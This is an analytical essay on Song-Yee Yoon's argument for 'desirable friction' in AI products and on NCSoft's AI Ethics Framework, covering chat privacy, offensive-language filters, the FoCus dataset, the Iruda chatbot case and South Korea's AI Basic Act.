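By 2026 Yoon was writing about AI products as an investor. In the essay *Friction As a Feature, Not a Bug*, she argues that technology companies are wrong to treat all effort as waste. Some effort is pointless and people are glad to be rid of it, but some is what the psychologist Robert Bjork called "desirable difficulty", a struggle that makes people learn more deeply and remember for longer. A junior lawyer who drafts hundreds of similar contracts learns to notice risks. If AI drafts them all, the firm saves time,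 but the lawyer may never acquire that judgment.

She applies the same reasoning to democracy. Citizens have to meet opposing views and weigh claims for themselves, which is slow and often unpleasant, and AI can give them a conclusion without that work. Her older concern about machine bias is that people who trust a computer too much may accept a wrong answer. She now adds that even a right answer can leave them less able to think the question through. The preprint *Against Frictionless AI* extends the point to personal life, where loneliness helps push people to seek each other out.

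The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Yoon admits that the two kinds of effort can look the same from outside, and she offers no test for telling them apart. Her examples from law, finance and medicine are plausible, but she gives no evidence that people in those jobs have lost skills to AI. The same task can also be useful practice for a beginner and a waste of time for an expert, so a product might need to treat beginners and experts differently.

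Yoon leaves the remedy to the market. She predicts that products with the right kind of friction will win, and she names two companies in her own fund as examples: Constella, which helps users organise their thoughts, and Laurel, which automates the recording of working hours. She may be right about both, but the buyer of an AI tool is often not the person it harms. A law firm that automates its contracts saves money this year, while the harm falls on junior lawyers and on the clients they will advise ten years later.

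## What NCSoft did, and where it stood in Korean debates on AI ethics

NCSoft announced the NC AI Ethics Framework in August 2021, together with its first sustainability report. Yoon chaired the company's ESG committee at the time, so the framework is the best evidence of how a company applied ideas like hers. Its three core values are data privacy, unbiasedness and transparency. NCSoft (2021) promised to protect users' data, keep social bias out of its technology and make the technology easy to understand.

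NCSoft's *[NC] AI Ethics Framework* (2022) gives the details in three articles, one for each value. The articles don't quote Yoon, and they are more reliable evidence of the company's position than of hers.

### Data privacy

To build software that understands game chat, a company has to study real chat, in which players sometimes reveal bank account or national identity numbers. NCSoft promised to remove or replace such details before using text for research. It based its definition of personal information on Korean law and academic papers, and applied the rule to public datasets as well as its own, including older data it had kept unaltered.

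The company also said it would not record players' identities when it logged how its AI behaved. Its example was the Mirror War, a battle against AI-controlled fighters in Lineage. Players might not mind NCSoft knowing who took part, but they would dislike feeling that it watched every move.

Some employees still have to see personal information, because someone must mark the names in a text before software can learn to find them. These employees receive training and sign a pledge, and a log records what they do with the data. NCSoft admitted that these measures can't prevent all misconduct.

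These promises are specific but barely cover consent. NCSoft criticised the use of personal information to train AI without clear notice or permission, yet it described no way for players to keep their chats out of its research. Even with names removed, a friend may recognise a player from their town, job and team.

### Offensive language and bias

Most of the work that NCSoft described under "unbiased" concerned offensive language. Its researchers compiled a glossary of curses, sexual harassment and other "unethical expressions", sorted it into four grades and worked out a response to each. They had begun collecting examples for PAIGE, the company's baseball app, where fans could use fairly strong language. The company was developing three kinds of filter:

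- Word patterns: the software looks for terms in the glossary.
- Similar sentences: it compares a new sentence with known offensive ones, which can catch a rewording.
- Context: it considers the conversation as a whole. "Go back to the kitchen" contains no offensive word, but it is an insult if a player says it to a woman who has just lost a battle.

In October 2022, only part of this was in use. PAIGE 4.0 filtered Grade 1 terms, and NCSoft planned to add Grade 2 in PAIGE2022. Other games would get a simpler filter based on their operations teams' lists of forbidden words.

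When translating game chat, NCSoft handled slurs separately, using a list of substitutes for expressions that disparage a race or nation. It wanted the translation to be as neutral as possible and tried to update the list for events such as the war in Ukraine. This may reduce conflict between players from different countries. But a player who receives a polite version of an insult doesn't know what the other person wrote and can't report it. Someone at NCSoft has to decide which words to soften, and Yoon says developers must answer for choices of this kind.

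NCSoft came closest to Yoon's argument when it discussed context. It wrote that policing only openly biased statements would let it deny responsibility for hatred that depends on the situation. It therefore wanted its AI to be polite as well as unbiased, for instance by changing the subject when a user expressed prejudice. It also wanted developers to keep asking what counts as unethical.

Even a perfect filter would leave much of Yoon's concern unaddressed. A game can pass every test for offensive language even if all forty of its heroes are men. Filters don't determine who chooses the characters or whose writing goes into the training data.

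NCSoft's 2021 sustainability report covered characters under a separate diversity programme. The company said it checked its games for diversity and inclusion and did research to develop characters that reflected users' preferences. But preferences are a poor guide to diversity, because if most paying players prefer male heroes, research into their preferences will support making more of them.

### Transparency

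NCSoft explained why transparency matters with the example of a job applicant interviewed by an AI system. The applicant may wonder whether the system gives more weight to their gaze and voice than to their answers. NCSoft said it wanted explainable AI, meaning AI whose decisions people can understand, and pointed to the more than ten research papers and the open-source code it had released in 2021.

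Its other examples included a conference talk on the AI fighters in Lineage, which learned by playing against themselves, and a paper on separating timbre from pitch in synthetic singing. Other researchers can learn from such work, but it would not help the job applicant or a player who wants to know why a filter blocked a message.

The company's tools for studying AI behaviour are more useful for this purpose. They save the intermediate steps of a decision and display them as graphs, so that staff can tell a deliberate action from a bug and trace the cause of a player's complaint. But only staff see the graphs. The tools also check whether a system does what its designers intended, whereas Yoon objected to the designers' intentions in the case of the male heroes.

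### The FoCus dataset

NCSoft also presented FoCus, a dataset of conversations that it built with Korea University, as a contribution to transparency. In *Call for Customized Conversation*, Jang, Lim and colleagues (2021) wrote that they wanted programs to give factual answers that suit the person asking. Such a program would not, for example, recommend a steakhouse to a vegetarian.

The dataset contains 14,452 conversations about landmarks, with 173,424 utterances. Paid workers wrote them through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker described an imaginary user in five sentences, such as "I am from Australia", then wrote both sides of a conversation between that user and a machine, using a Wikipedia article. The worker also marked the sentences that each of the machine's answers drew on, so that readers can trace an answer to its source and developers can train a program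 to choose the right source.

With this training, BART, a small language model, picked the right piece of knowledge 73 percent of the time, up from 14 percent without it. The results for choosing personal facts were less convincing. All six models trained on this task scored exactly 67.83 percent. Jang and colleagues took the figure as the upper limit for these models, but the models may have all given the same default answer.

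An answer can be tailored to the user and still be wrong. When asked about Thorps Building, a commercial building in Australia, a version of BART trained to use only personal facts called it a historic burial ground "located in Australia where you are from". The personal detail might make the mistake more persuasive.

NCSoft claimed more for FoCus than the research supports. It said the dataset could produce conversation as good as that of "ultra-large" models at much lower cost, but Jang and colleagues didn't test any ultra-large models. In their survey, people rated the fluency of human-written replies at 4.15 out of 5 and the better model's replies at 3.13. NCSoft also said that FoCus had not been "directly applied to commercial services", so players can't learn from it how any of the company's products makes decisions.

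*K-PERM* (2023), a paper by other researchers on personalised replies, used the FoCus conversations. This is evidence that the data was useful for research, but not that anyone adopted NCSoft's ethical principles.

### Outside checks

No outside audit of NCSoft's work on AI bias or explainability appears to be public. The company described a four-stage test of an AI system's impact, from data creation to the finished service, but published no results. In October 2022 it was still testing which offensive statements its system could and could not prevent.

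Outsiders have checked NCSoft's privacy practices. The company's *DATA PROTECTION* lists a certificate, valid until January 2028, under ISO/IEC 27701, an international standard for managing personal information. The standard doesn't cover whether a chat filter is fair.

The company's ESG ratings may be deserved, but they don't resolve that question either, because they cover the whole company, from its climate policy to its board. According to Inven Global's *NC Publishes 'ESG PLAYBOOK 2025' Detailing Sustainability Strategy*, the company's sixth sustainability report still covered "responsible technology" in 2026, and the rating firm MSCI had given the company its top grade, AAA. In 2021 Yoon said that NCSoft did not want to do "good things that will catch other's eyes" merely to improve its grades.

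NCSoft could test the filter directly without much difficulty. It could ask several people to judge a sample of chat messages, compare their judgments with the filter's and publish the error rates. It could then check whether the filter blocked harmless messages from some groups of players more often than from others.

### Iruda and other companies' principles

Korean companies had been publishing AI principles since January 2018, when Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, issued a charter for its algorithms. Kakao promised to guard against discrimination, follow ethical standards in collecting training data, prevent tampering and explain its algorithms to users. It later added clauses on inclusion and protecting children.

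The chatbot Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, made AI ethics a far more urgent subject. The start-up Scatter Lab released it in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old female student, and it quickly attracted hundreds of thousands of users. Some of them sexually harassed the chatbot, and it produced hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks.

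Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps for relationship advice. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won for misusing personal information. Korean news outlets named NCSoft as one of Scatter Lab's investors.

Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, published five AI ethics principles in February 2021, a month after Iruda's withdrawal. The principles, developed with researchers at Seoul National University, covered human-centred development, diversity, explainability, safety and privacy. LG AI Research published its own principles in August 2022, covering humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. It later began publishing yearly reports on how it applied them.

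NCSoft's framework came between the two. Yoon had been speaking about AI ethics since 2019, before Iruda, but Iruda may explain some of the company's priorities. NCSoft wrote that it had stepped up its collection of hateful expressions at the beginning of 2021 and introduced stricter handling of personal information that year in response to public demand, though it did not mention Iruda. In 2024, Asia Economy still cited Iruda when it warned that games could also convey biased messages or treat players unfairly.

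The companies' lists overlap heavily, but NCSoft's was the shortest and did not include accountability, which is surprising because its president argued that developers must answer for their systems. The framework explains how NCSoft will handle data and offensive language, but not who will be accountable to a player when a system causes harm.

### What was distinctive, and who took it up

NCSoft was unusual among game companies in running an AI ethics programme as part of its ESG work and linking it to conversations with university scholars. Kang reported that AI ethics was one of the ESG committee's four themes, alongside future generations, disadvantaged people and the environment. This gave the subject a senior sponsor and a place in a yearly report. But companies write ESG reports largely for investors, who may care more about a scandal that lowers the share price than about a small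 bias that players never notice.

There is little sign that others copied the programme. Asia Economy described Nexon's ethics committee alongside NCSoft's guidelines without suggesting that one had inspired the other. Researchers did use the FoCus data. Nothing indicates that officials relied on NCSoft's principles when they wrote Korea's rules.

By then, NCSoft was one of many Korean organizations addressing AI ethics. *A Tough Balancing Act*, an account of Korean AI governance, describes guidelines from several public bodies, principles from various technology companies and numerous bills in the legislature. It concludes that trying to promote AI and make it safe at the same time has led to confusion and some inconsistency.

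### Who gets a say

Korean digital-rights advocates have a more basic objection, that companies write their own principles. In May 2021, 120 civil society organisations called for an AI policy that would protect human rights, safety and democracy. They wanted binding law, public information about AI systems, and both remedies and a role in policymaking for people harmed by those systems. Groups such as the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet have since objected that the government listens mainly to industry and technical experts.

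NCSoft mentioned a case in which South Korea's Ministry of Justice had provided images of people's faces to an AI developer for a system to identify and track travellers at immigration. Travellers can't switch to another immigration service. They had no say in the plan, and better principles at the developer would not have given them one.

Yoon objects when one group sets the rules for everyone, and that objection applies to NCSoft too, though less strongly because players can leave a game. Yoon discussed AI with university scholars, and the company's researchers decided which expressions were offensive, but the framework gave players no formal part in that decision. Players should therefore have had a role in writing the rules for their own conversations. They would not always agree, but they would know better than researchers which insults drive people out of a game.

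### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, the act combines 19 bills and provides for a national AI plan, a National AI Committee, an AI Safety Institute and support for the industry.

The Act puts the strictest duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for health care, hiring and loans. These companies must manage risks, protect users, keep records and have people supervise the system. As far as is technically possible, they must also be able to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the general content of the training data. Such an explanation is much closer to what NCSoft's job applicant needed than a research paper is.

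Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, must tell users about it and label its output. These requirements are the most likely to affect games, since an ordinary game character is not high-impact AI. The largest models are subject to extra safety requirements. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

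The Act lets companies and universities set up their own ethics committees, which leaves room for the self-regulation that Yoon favoured in 2019. Rights groups criticised it for not banning any uses of AI outright and for giving too little protection to people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it themselves. A rejected job applicant is one example, because the employer is the one using the software.

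### NC AI and technological independence

Lee Yeonsu, who has run NCSoft's AI spin-off, NC AI, since 2025, was one of the researchers behind FoCus, so some of the people from the earlier projects are still there. It is unclear whether NC AI still follows the earlier principles. It does not appear to have publicly adopted the NC AI Ethics Framework, and NCSoft's commitment to responsible technology is not evidence of what NC AI does.

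Inven Global's article on NCSoft's 2026 sustainability report ends with a note that a product from NCSoft's subsidiary NC AI helped translate the article from Korean and that a native English speaker then edited it. The games site chose to add this note, but it is a good example of transparency. Readers learn where AI was involved and who checked the result, without needing to understand how the model works.

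NC AI also joined the government's effort to reduce Korea's dependence on foreign AI. In August 2025 the government chose it to lead one of five teams building a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. The government dropped NC AI's team after the first evaluation in January 2026. It dropped Naver's team in the same round because officials judged that Naver's model, which used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, was not independent enough.

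Yoon thinks Korea should aim to be able to verify technology and choose what suits it, rather than to be self-sufficient. By that standard, a foreign component is acceptable if Korean engineers can test it and replace it when necessary. This is more realistic than building everything at home, and it fits her warning about machine bias, since a Korean model can also be biased.

Her approach has its own drawbacks. Korea can choose only among the models that foreign companies and governments allow it to use, and a supplier may refuse to give outsiders enough access to test a model properly. Verification also takes skilled people, many of whom learn by building large models. Korea may therefore need to build some of its own models even if it mostly uses other countries'. Yoon also has a financial interest in the question, because a Korea that buys freely from abroad is a better market for the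 Silicon Valley companies she funds.
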